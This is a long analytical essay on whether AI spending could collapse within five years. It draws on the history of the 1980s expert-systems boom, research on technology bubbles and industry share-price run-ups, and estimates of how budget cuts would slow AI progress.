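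Software lies between mathematics and everyday life in how easily results can be checked. Automatic tests can show that a program runs correctly, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is clear and easy to change. The tests can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, because many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

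Whether an acceptance rate of about half is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a maintainer takes 30 minutes to review a change and the model tries again after each rejection. At 49.1 per cent, the maintainer spends about 61 minutes reviewing for each accepted change. That saves about three-quarters of the time on a change that would have taken four hours to write by hand, but loses 21 minutes on one that would have taken 40 minutes. DEC's experts needed about an hour to check one of XCON's layouts, so XCON could save labour only once people stopped checking all of its work.

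### Gains in company accounts

People are poor judges of whether AI saves them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Joel Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools are now much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to doubt savings based on users' estimates, including some of those from the 1980s.

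At the museum's meeting, Brian McCune recalled defence officials making one of the largest of those claims, that a single military logistics system had saved enough to pay for all the department's AI work for 25 years. DARPA alone spent $187 million on AI research in 1988, and 25 years at that rate would be about $4.7 billion. Spending was lower in earlier years, but the claim would still require enormous savings, and McCune did not say how anyone had calculated them.

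The much-quoted finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots fail has the opposite problem, because its test of success is strict. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the NANDA project at MIT, draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. To count as a success, a project had to have a measurable effect on profit within about six months of the pilot, so saving staff time without changing the accounts was not enough.

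The researchers also reported how far organisations got with AI tools made for a particular business task. About 60 per cent had evaluated one, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into regular use. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore about 75 per cent, not 95. By comparison, about 40 per cent of organisations had deployed a general chatbot. The survey drew mostly on willing participants and is too small for any of these figures to be precise.

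Gill found that a third of early expert systems survived, but those systems were already in commercial use in 1987. A fair comparison with today's AI would require listing the systems in use in 2025 and asking each owner in 2030 whether theirs is still in use.

The survey finding that 78 per cent of organisations use AI is a much weaker test, because an organisation counts if it uses AI in a single function. A company that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

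A real gain can also be too small to show in company accounts. XCON was the best-known success of the expert systems boom, but its $25 million was less than 0.3 per cent of DEC's revenue of about $9.4 billion in the 1987 financial year. The lack of a visible effect on profit is therefore weak evidence that AI is not working for its buyers.

Companies that sell AI cannot rely on gains that their customers keep. DEC kept the savings from XCON, and the sellers of expert-system shells and Lisp machines got none of them. Likewise, a bank that saves money with AI helps pay for data centres only if it passes some of the savings on to its AI suppliers.

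## Whether progress stops when funding falls

AI research kept advancing through the slump of the 1990s, so progress can continue when funding falls. But the most important work of that period ran on modest budgets, often inside companies that did not call it AI, and researchers could wait for ordinary computers to get faster. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing. A rough calculation suggests that halving research budgets today would slow progress to between a quarter and a little over half of its present pace. Progress would nearly stop only if the cut were much deeper.

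### Research during the slump

Speech recognition shows how research could advance while the AI industry shrank. Most AI researchers of the 1970s thought a computer had to understand language before it could transcribe it. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead wrote a program that learned from examples how likely each word was to follow another, and used those odds to choose between words that sound alike. The program learned from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed into its computers while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984, according to Communications of the ACM, the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking gave usable transcriptions of continuous speech on a home computer.

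Other fields changed in the same way. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks gave AI a sound way to update beliefs on new evidence, in place of arbitrary confidence scores like the certainty factors in MYCIN. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training neural networks with several layers. In 1996, NCR built Bell Labs' digit-reading networks into its commercial cheque readers.

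The money for these projects came from outside AI budgets. IBM hoped speech recognition would sell mainframes and did not regard Jelinek's work on it as AI. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied training data for the Bell Labs work. A forecaster who added up the budgets of everything called AI would have missed much of the research that led to today's systems.

The fall of more than two-thirds in how often books mentioned AI also exaggerates the field's decline, because by 2010 many researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. By the 2010s, the neural networks conference that began in 1987 was much larger than the main AI conference.

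Two other developments are weaker evidence of resilience than they seem. The 1991 model curriculum made AI a core subject but gave it only nine lecture hours, and a task force had already named AI as a core area in 1988, so the curriculum mostly reflects the boom. South Korea's AI publications rose along with its funding, so the slump was not worldwide, but the country was a small part of the field.

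### What the slump cost

Some knowledge disappeared with the companies that held it. Peter Hart's company Syntelligence built expert systems for managers who assess financial risk. At the Computer History Museum meeting, the historian Hansen Hsu relayed Hart's account that after the company was sold, its knowledge stayed inside the buyer, no new graduate students learned it, and people were having to reinvent it. The rules would soon have gone out of date, as Paul Harmon pointed out, but the experience of building such systems lasts longer.

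Technical knowledge could also be lost if today's AI developers failed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If a company with such secrets failed, its staff would take some of them to other employers, but others might be lost in a buyer's files. Open-weight models would remain available, because anyone can keep a copy.

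The loss of people is harder to show, because established professors mostly stayed and the people harmed were those starting their careers. The field also lost prestige, and no one won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for AI between 1995 and 2010.

Neural networks took 26 years to get from the 1986 training method to AlexNet, the image recognition program that won them wide attention in 2012. More money could have shortened this. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, it improved about 8,000-fold, so a program that ran on $1,000 worth of graphics cards in 2012 would have needed about $8 million of hardware in 1986. DARPA could have afforded that, but nobody yet had the large set of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from.

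But the boom had not paid for neural networks either. According to Communications of the ACM, Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, one of the two most popular in AI, dismissed them in two sentences. The slump may even have helped them, because the failure of expert systems made researchers more willing to try other approaches. So it is hard to blame the 26 years on the fall in funding.

### Why cheap research may no longer be enough

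In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students went to Microsoft for a summer project on speech. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Small teams could do this because computers had become cheap for reasons unrelated to AI. Buyers of home computers and video games paid for the improvements, and AlexNet ran on graphics chips designed for games.

Small teams can still have good ideas, but they may not be able to tell which ones are good. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger (10²⁵). A university group that could afford only the small run would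 see a 10 per cent gain and might drop the idea.

In the 1990s, AI researchers lost their grants, but their computers kept improving because other markets drove the development of better chips. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so if they stopped buying, chip makers would have less reason to design better ones.

### The ceiling on training budgets

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, has made the main argument that AI progress must slow around 2030. The forum commenter aogara made a similar one in 2023. Kokotajlo's version, from a debate in about 2025, runs as follows:

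1. The largest training run of 2020 cost about $3 million to $5 million.
2. The cost of the largest run then grew about 300-fold in five years, or a little over threefold a year.
3. Another five years at that rate would lead to a $500 billion training run in 2030.
4. Technology companies cannot afford that, so spending has to grow more slowly.
5. Progress depends partly on larger runs, so it slows too, unless AI has by then automated enough of the economy to pay for them.

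Training runs also face physical limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated that a run of about 2×10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, would be feasible by 2030. Finding enough electricity and chips for a larger run would be very hard.

New figures from Anthropic weaken the second step. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $190 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. Kokotajlo's trend implies a cost of about $5 billion for the largest run of 2026.

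The comparison is not quite fair, because the trend is about the largest runs. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. But Vladimir Nesov replied that it covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the biggest may have used more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, took the price of Anthropic's Mythos model, about five times higher than before, as a sign that the model was about five times larger. Suppose its training also took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $950 million. At Kokotajlo's growth rate, runs would then reach $500 billion in about 2032 instead of 2030, or in 2033 if they started from $190 million.

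The whole industry's spending faces the same ceiling and is closer to it. Nvidia's data-centre sales have more than doubled in a year, to an annual rate of about $430 billion. Four more years of that growth would take them to about $8 trillion a year, more than a quarter of present US output. So growth still has to slow sharply by about 2030, even though single training runs have turned out to be cheaper than outsiders thought.

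Kokotajlo's argument implies slower growth rather than a crash. Spending could level off at a very high figure without meeting the definition of an investment collapse. It could also keep growing if customers pay, which is the exception in the fifth step. AI does not have to automate the whole economy for that, but its revenue has to grow about as fast as spending.

### How much progress comes from computing

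Kaplan argues that better algorithms, not bigger budgets, account for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. If so, a ceiling on budgets might not end most progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's disclosures, reports a similar claim from the co-founder Sam McCandlish, who expects progress to quicken even without much larger training runs. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

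Forecasters can estimate the share of progress due to algorithms from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and of the computing used for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, or about 2.6 doublings, meaning that the same result takes a sixth of the computing a year later. The estimated share depends heavily on which figure a forecaster uses for growth in training computing.

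| Growth in training computing | Doublings a year from computing | Doublings a year from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, close to Kokotajlo's trend with an allowance for better chips | 2.0 | 2.6 | 56% |
| 1.7-fold a year, from GPT-4 in 2023 to 10²⁶ operations in 2026 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 77% |

The second row assumes GPT-4's training took about 2×10²⁵ operations, as Epoch AI's comparison implies, and compares models from two different companies. Even so, the range of 56 to 77 per cent is close to the 60 to 80 per cent that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests. The sixfold figure could also be too low, because Kaplan thinks public estimates of how much computing models used have typically been too high, and an overestimate makes a model's training look less efficient than it was.

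Results from particular models also suggest that progress doesn't depend on scale alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists scores on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The differences came from reinforcement learning, which also takes computing power.

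Progress can also speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since early 2026 OpenAI's models had been improving at text prediction about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Their gains on capability tests had sped up much less. Larger training runs and better methods both improve prediction, so the acceleration alone doesn't show how much of it came from higher spending.

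Anthropic benefits from appearing efficient, since it competes with richer companies and sold shares to the public in November. But the disclosure also gave its rivals useful information, and McCandlish argued for tighter regulation that would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A slump would also do less damage if AI could do some of the research itself. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included.

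Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and the computing used to test their ideas. If both matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra guesses tenfold, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though people often overestimate how much time AI saves them.

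METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company whose budget was growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

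pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the company also buys ten times as much computing, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up and computing for 45 per cent. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration would then be 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, or 44 per cent.

How much a funding cut would slow progress depends partly on which account is right. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, much of it could continue after a cut to the computing budget for experiments. If the extra experiments caused nearly half, that part would end as soon as the company stopped paying for them.

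Other explanations for the acceleration are even less favourable to a company short of money, because they depend on changes it could not repeat with a smaller budget. The pseudonymous blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 may come from the same technique arriving later. Todd, writing before METR's report, suggested that an unusually large increase in training computing could also have brought future gains forward.

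AI labour runs on chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. A developer that loses part of its computing budget therefore loses some of both inputs in Greenblatt's formula, whereas a professor without a grant in the 1990s could still think about research problems.

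The cost of AI labour should fall quickly. If the cost of running a model fell sixfold a year, as the cost of training one does, a developer whose budget was halved could buy three times as much AI labour of the same quality a year later. If it fell only 2.4-fold, the developer could still buy 20% more than before the cut.

### What a halving of budgets would do

If companies halved their spending on chips, their computing capacity would not halve. Suppose that spending doubles every year until it reaches $100 billion, then halves and stays at $50 billion, and that every chip works for five years. At the peak, the chips in use would have cost $194 billion.

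| Years after the peak | Spending that year | Cost of all chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100bn | $194bn |
| 1 | $50bn | $238bn |
| 2 | $50bn | $275bn |
| 3 | $50bn | $300bn |
| 4 | $50bn | $300bn |
| 5 | $50bn | $250bn |

The stock of chips would grow for three years after the collapse, and after five years it would still be 29 per cent above its level in the peak year. Newer chips also do more work for each dollar. Chip rents would probably fall, which would help any researcher who still had money. The dot-com crash had a similar effect on property. It left offices empty across Silicon Valley, and the Computer History Museum bought its building, the former sales headquarters of Silicon Graphics, for $25 million.

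AI developers would suffer more if investors stopped covering their losses. A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year, $4 billion on serving customers and $6 billion on research, and earns $5 billion. Without investors, it could spend only the $5 billion it earns. It could not cut the $4 billion without losing customers, so it would have $1 billion left for research. Halving its total budget would therefore cut its research budget to a sixth. OpenAI's sales covered about 43 per cent of its spending in 2024, so it would have faced a similar choice.

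Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on progress. The table assumes that training runs stop growing, so all further progress comes from algorithms. It uses the two estimates of algorithms' share of today's progress.

| Change in research | Algorithmic progress, as a share of today's pace | Overall progress if algorithms provide 56% today | Overall progress if algorithms provide 77% today |
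|---|---|---|---|
| Computing halves, labour stays the same | 73% | 41% | 56% |
| Computing and labour both halve | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Both fall to a sixth | 17% | 9% | 13% |

With both inputs halved, models would still become about 2.4 times as efficient every year, which is much slower than now but far from a stall. If companies also halved the size of their training runs, efficiency gains at that rate would make up for it in about nine months. Only the deepest cut comes close to a stall, and it would have to hit the whole field, not one developer. Google and Microsoft can pay for research with profits from their other businesses, as IBM and AT&T did in the 1990s.

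The table probably overstates progress during long slumps. The sixfold estimate comes from years in which training runs were growing, so Davidson's point about large runs applies. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a measured gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when the run stays the same size. The same proportion would turn a sixfold gain into about a fourfold one, though Davidson thinks the real effect is small. The formula also leaves out Cotra's point that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Until recently, companies made up for that by hiring more people and buying more computing every year, so if their budgets stayed flat after the cut, progress would keep slowing.

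## Which past episodes belong in the comparison

The chance of such a cut depends partly on how often past booms have ended in one. A forecaster can choose from at least four reference classes: earlier slumps in AI, investment booms around new technologies, sharp rises in an industry's share prices, and other software markets of the 1980s. Their collapse rates range from about 50 to 100 per cent, but "collapse" means something different in each. The 1980s AI boom and today's also tend to fit different classes. The 1980s boom involved little construction and was too small to move a whole industry's share prices, while today's involves hundreds of billions of dollars of construction.

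### How many AI slumps there have been

Most histories count two AI winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. The case for the 1970s winter begins with extravagant predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Senator describes the setbacks that followed. A 1966 report judged machine translation a failure. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the time, could not compute some basic logical functions. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI research in Britain. DARPA, then called ARPA, also stopped funding the Stanford Research Institute robot project that Peter Hart worked on.

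Haigh (2023) argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s, with more organisations, larger conferences and fuller classes. Haigh's lecture slides show a 2.8-fold increase in five years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, most likely in the membership of the field's main professional group. Computing as a whole grew about as fast. According to *Communications of the ACM*, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, equivalent to a 2.5-fold rise every five years. AI kept pace with a booming subject, which is hard to reconcile with a winter.

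Both accounts could be true of different people. According to a summary by TWiT, a podcast network, Haigh said in an interview that the cuts hit elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and that the idea of a deep freeze came mainly from insiders there. Suppose funding for those laboratories fell from $9 million to $4.5 million while funding for everyone else rose from $3 million to $6 million. Researchers at the laboratories would remember a disaster, but the national total would have fallen by only 12.5 per cent, from $12 million to $10.5 million.

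The 1970s are a poor match for the 1980s. The first expert system companies date from around 1980, so there was almost no AI industry to collapse. Progress did not stall either, since Stanford researchers built MYCIN, the model for the later industry, during that decade. The evidence for an investment collapse is mostly cuts at a few laboratories.

Removing the 1970s winter from the list lowers the base rate only if the enthusiasm of the 1960s still counts as a boom. The usual count has two AI booms, both of which ended in a winter. If the 1960s were a boom without a winter, the rate falls to one in two. If the enthusiasm was too small to count as a boom, the 1980s are the only case and the rate is one in one.

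The disappointment over self-driving cars, from about 2018 to 2023, fits the comparison poorly. Companies missed one deadline after another, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. But investment in the field was still above its ten-year average in 2021, and the disappointment affected one use of AI while spending on the rest of the field was rising. Self-driving cars also come to mind first because they disappointed people. If they count, so should every other use of AI that attracted a boom, including successes such as speech recognition.

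### Booms around new technologies

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch avoid this bias by starting from a list of important innovations instead of a list of crashes. They compare the usual approach to studying what winning racehorses eat without checking what the losers ate. They used share prices, newspapers and business histories to find out whether each of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 had attracted speculation. They then tested their explanation of why some had on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery.

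They call a large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which many inexperienced investors bought shares on the strength of a popular story. Four factors made a bubble more likely:

1. **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from radio sets or from transmitters, so investors could bet on all three.
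2. **Pure plays.** Investors need to be able to buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on the new technology.
3. **A story that brings investors together.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation-related companies sold shares to the public.
4. **Novice investors.** Between the early 1990s and 2000, the share of venture capital deals made by firms with less than five years in the business rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

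The early history of electric lighting shows how much the last factor can matter. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with 12 arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly held on to their shares, which had almost no public market. About 40 dubious lighting companies also tried to raise money in the city, apparently with little success. In London, shares in companies using the same technology traded on a stock exchange that gave buyers two weeks to pay. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. That May, shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

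Radio had a clear boom and bust. The Radio Corporation of America's shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Television and the telephone had milder versions. Insulin had no boom and bust, despite its dramatic effect on children's health, and neither did polyester or the laser. Goldfarb and Kirsch also discuss technologies that never had a bubble, though their theory predicted one. Because they set out to explain bubbles, their comparisons between technologies are more useful here than an overall frequency. The frequency that best matches today's boom is Gildea's three-in-four rate for booms that needed a large physical buildout.

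The definition of a bust can decide whether a case counts. Goldfarb and Kirsch used old Boston newspapers to reconstruct the price of Bell's telephone shares, which rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883 and then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. That 49 per cent fall counts as a bust if the threshold is 40 per cent but not if it is 50, although the telephone's prospects are the same either way.

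A technology can do well or badly after a bust. *The Bubble Triangle* connects bubbles with railways, bicycles, cars, fibre optics and the internet, and argues that they may fund projects that a fully efficient market would not finance to the same extent. British railway shares fell by about 60 per cent between 1845 and 1850, but the railways remained. London's lighting bubble did more harm. After it, the gas companies encouraged Parliament to pass a restrictive law, and much of London remained without electric light into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it.

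### Sharp rises in share prices

The economist Eugene Fama, known for arguing that markets price shares efficiently, says nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this view on American industries from 1928 to 2012. They looked for every industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They used a further test over five years to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. A crash meant a fall of at least 40 per cent from any point in the next two years.

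They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 crashed. They then repeated the exercise in other countries and with larger and smaller price rises.

| Rise over two years | US run-ups | Crashed | Foreign run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
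| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. Over the two years after the shares doubled, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent and the other 19 gained 46 per cent, so the average return was about zero. Selling all 40 would have avoided the crashes but missed equally large gains. Timing the sale was also difficult, because the industries that crashed rose another 30 per cent on average and peaked an average of six months after the run-up first qualified. Software shares qualified in March 1999 and rose another 59 per cent before they fell.

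Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, more companies had issued new shares, the rise had accelerated, younger firms had gained the most, and the whole market had become more expensive relative to earnings. Heavy trading was common both in industries that crashed and in those that did not. Sales growth did not help identify which American industries would crash, although it had some predictive power abroad. AI companies' large and fast-growing sales are the usual reason for expecting today's boom to end better. Such sales may well protect spending on AI, but in the American data they did little to protect shareholders.

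The 40 run-ups began in only 25 different calendar years, so they are not 40 independent cases. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all qualified in 1928 or 1929, and the dot-com boom accounts for at least four more. The true crash rate could therefore differ noticeably from 53 per cent, although the similar foreign rate is reassuring.

The 1980s AI boom is not in this class because no American industry qualified between October 1980 and October 1992. Symbolics and IntelliCorp were publicly traded, but they were tiny parts of industries that included companies such as IBM and DEC. The 53 per cent rate therefore contains no information about Lisp machines or expert systems.

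Today's boom could be too big to qualify under the same test. Suppose AI companies make up a third of the stock market, their shares double and all other shares stay flat. The market rises by 33 per cent, so AI companies beat it by only 67 percentage points, short of the 100 required. Their shares would have to rise by 150 per cent to qualify. A crash in share prices can also begin while spending is still growing, as the recent fall in Nvidia's shares showed, although the test applies to whole industries, not single companies.

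### Relational databases

Relational databases came from IBM's research division and the University of California, Berkeley. They had much in common with expert systems, including researchers who won Turing Awards, but their market lasted.

The difference partly reflects how large organisations use computers. Senator gives the example of an airline booking that several agents may handle over several days. The agents all need the same up-to-date record, so the database is essential, and an AI program is useful only if it works closely with the database. Relational databases became basic equipment for every company, whereas an expert system usually helped with one task and needed its own specialists.

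Today's AI has features of both. Ordinary employees can use a chatbot without a knowledge engineer, and the same model can help nearly every department. But AI that does more than answer questions has to connect to a company's records and procedures, and expert systems often failed at that step.

Adding desktop publishing, whose market also grew during the 1980s, lowers this class's collapse rate from one in two to one in three. Neither figure is a proper base rate, because the cases were chosen for their outcomes. Historians use databases as a contrast because they succeeded, and forecasters use expert systems as a warning because they failed. A fair class would include every kind of software that looked promising in, say, 1984, before the outcomes were known, and track what became of each.

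### How the two booms score

The table compares the two AI booms on the features that mattered in each class. The entries are judgments, and some are uncertain.

| Feature | What it is linked to | 1980s AI | AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises far ahead of results | AI winters | Yes | Partly. Abilities have grown quickly, but customers' gains lag. |
| Dependence on a few funders | AI winters | Partly, on DARPA | Yes, on four large companies |
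| Uncertainty about who will profit | Bubbles | High | High |
| Pure plays with public shares | Bubbles | A few small ones | Nvidia, and Anthropic since November |
| A shared story | Bubbles | The race with Japan | Machines that could do most human work |
| Novice investors | Bubbles | Probably few | Probably many |
| Shares far ahead of the market | Crashes | Not for any whole industry | Depends on how one defines the industry |
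| New shares from many companies | Crashes | Some | Some, though the largest companies use profits and debt |
| Easy to use without specialists | Lasting markets | No | Yes for chatbots, less so for larger systems |

Goldfarb and Kirsch rate technologies from 0 to 8 by how likely they are to produce a bubble, with up to two points for each of four factors. The 1980s boom scores about 6 and today's scores 7 or 8. The main difference is who can invest. Expert systems were sold to companies, and few members of the public had used one. Millions of people use chatbots, and Goldfarb and Kirsch expect inexperienced investors to buy into products they understand, even when nobody knows which company will profit. Until recently, though, the public could not buy shares in the leading AI developers, much as most people in Cleveland could not invest in electric lighting.

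Ease of use, the last row of the table, makes today's AI more likely to keep its customers, which lowers the chance of an industry collapse. But it also makes a bubble in AI shares more likely, which raises the chance of a crash in share prices. A forecaster should therefore not add the rows into a single score for "collapse".

### Picking a class to suit a conclusion

A forecaster who already has an answer in mind can usually find a reference class that supports it. The run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues list can produce almost any base rate, depending on which ones the forecaster considers comparable to AI.

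| Class | Run-ups | Crashes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Computer software | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All US industries | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Software, computer hardware and electronic equipment | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Rises of at least 150 per cent | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Steel | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Individual industries have had far too few run-ups to support a forecast for AI, whether an optimist compares it to the aeroplane as a transformative technology or a pessimist compares it to steel because both depend on heavy industrial investment. Even if every run-up had a 53 per cent chance of crashing, all four aircraft run-ups would avoid a crash about 5 per cent of the time. With dozens of industries to choose from, a few are bound to have perfect records by luck.

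The class of very large price rises is also small, but there is better evidence for using it. The crash rate increases at each step from a 50 per cent rise to a 150 per cent rise, both in the United States and abroad. This gives a forecaster a reason to narrow the class by the size of the rise. The forecaster would need to find a similar pattern before narrowing it by industry.

A forecaster should choose which outcome to predict before choosing which past episodes to compare. A pension fund worried about its shares can learn a lot from price run-ups. A chip maker worried about orders needs cases in which buyers cut their spending, and price run-ups are only indirect evidence of such cuts. The 1980s software markets are more useful to an AI founder who wonders whether customers will stay. The forecaster should then write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they ended.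 Greenwood and colleagues did something similar when they declined to merge the dot-com industries into one episode. Merging them would have made sense in hindsight, but an investor in 1999 could not have known which industries belonged together.

### Are all the classes too loose?

A more radical objection is that no past episode resembles today's AI closely enough to be useful. Galanos (2023) gives one reason for thinking so, arguing against telling the history of AI as a series of winters and summers and connecting its development with that of the internet. Google and Amazon later built services on search and recommendation methods that came from AI research, so the AI slump and the internet boom of the 1990s were not separate events. A forecaster who counts one as an AI winter and the other as a technology boom may be treating parts of the same story as independent cases.

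Another complaint, from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people use the outside view to end an argument by naming a reference class, announcing its base rate and dismissing everything specific about the case. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* also discusses "reference-class tennis", in which two sides keep proposing rival classes until the forecast depends on intuition again.

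Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the discussion, which is how the best forecasters use one. Some classes are also more plausible than others, and even a wide range can be informative. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070, which gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. All of these are well below even odds, so someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must rely on other arguments. Comparing the classes also shows which assumptions lead to high or low estimates.

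The same approach works for the end of an AI boom. Most reference classes that start from a boom give rates of half or more. The lowest broad figure is the 14 per cent chance that any American industry crashes in any two-year period, whether or not it has boomed. Past booms don't support the view that a crash in AI shares is very unlikely, so a forecaster who holds it needs strong evidence about today's companies. It is easier to argue that AI spending is unlikely to halve, because most of these rates measure falls in share prices, and spending need not fall as far.

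## Turning the comparison into a probability

Counting past AI collapses gives about a 10 to 50 per cent chance that yearly AI spending will halve within five years. The count that best fits today's boom gives about 30 per cent, and adjusting for how today's companies differ from earlier ones lowers that to about 25 per cent. The range is wide because there have been few collapses and because forecasters can reasonably disagree about which years and which falls to count.

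### Defining the event

A forecast about "AI spending" has to specify whose spending, how to measure it and over what period. One workable definition uses the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft over four consecutive quarters. A collapse occurs if that total falls to half or less of its earlier peak from 2027 through 2031.

These four companies account for most spending on AI infrastructure, and they publish their figures every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. If 2026 were the peak, at $730 billion, the event would happen when the annual total fell to $365 billion. Amazon, the biggest spender, plans about $220 billion, so no company could cause the event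 alone.

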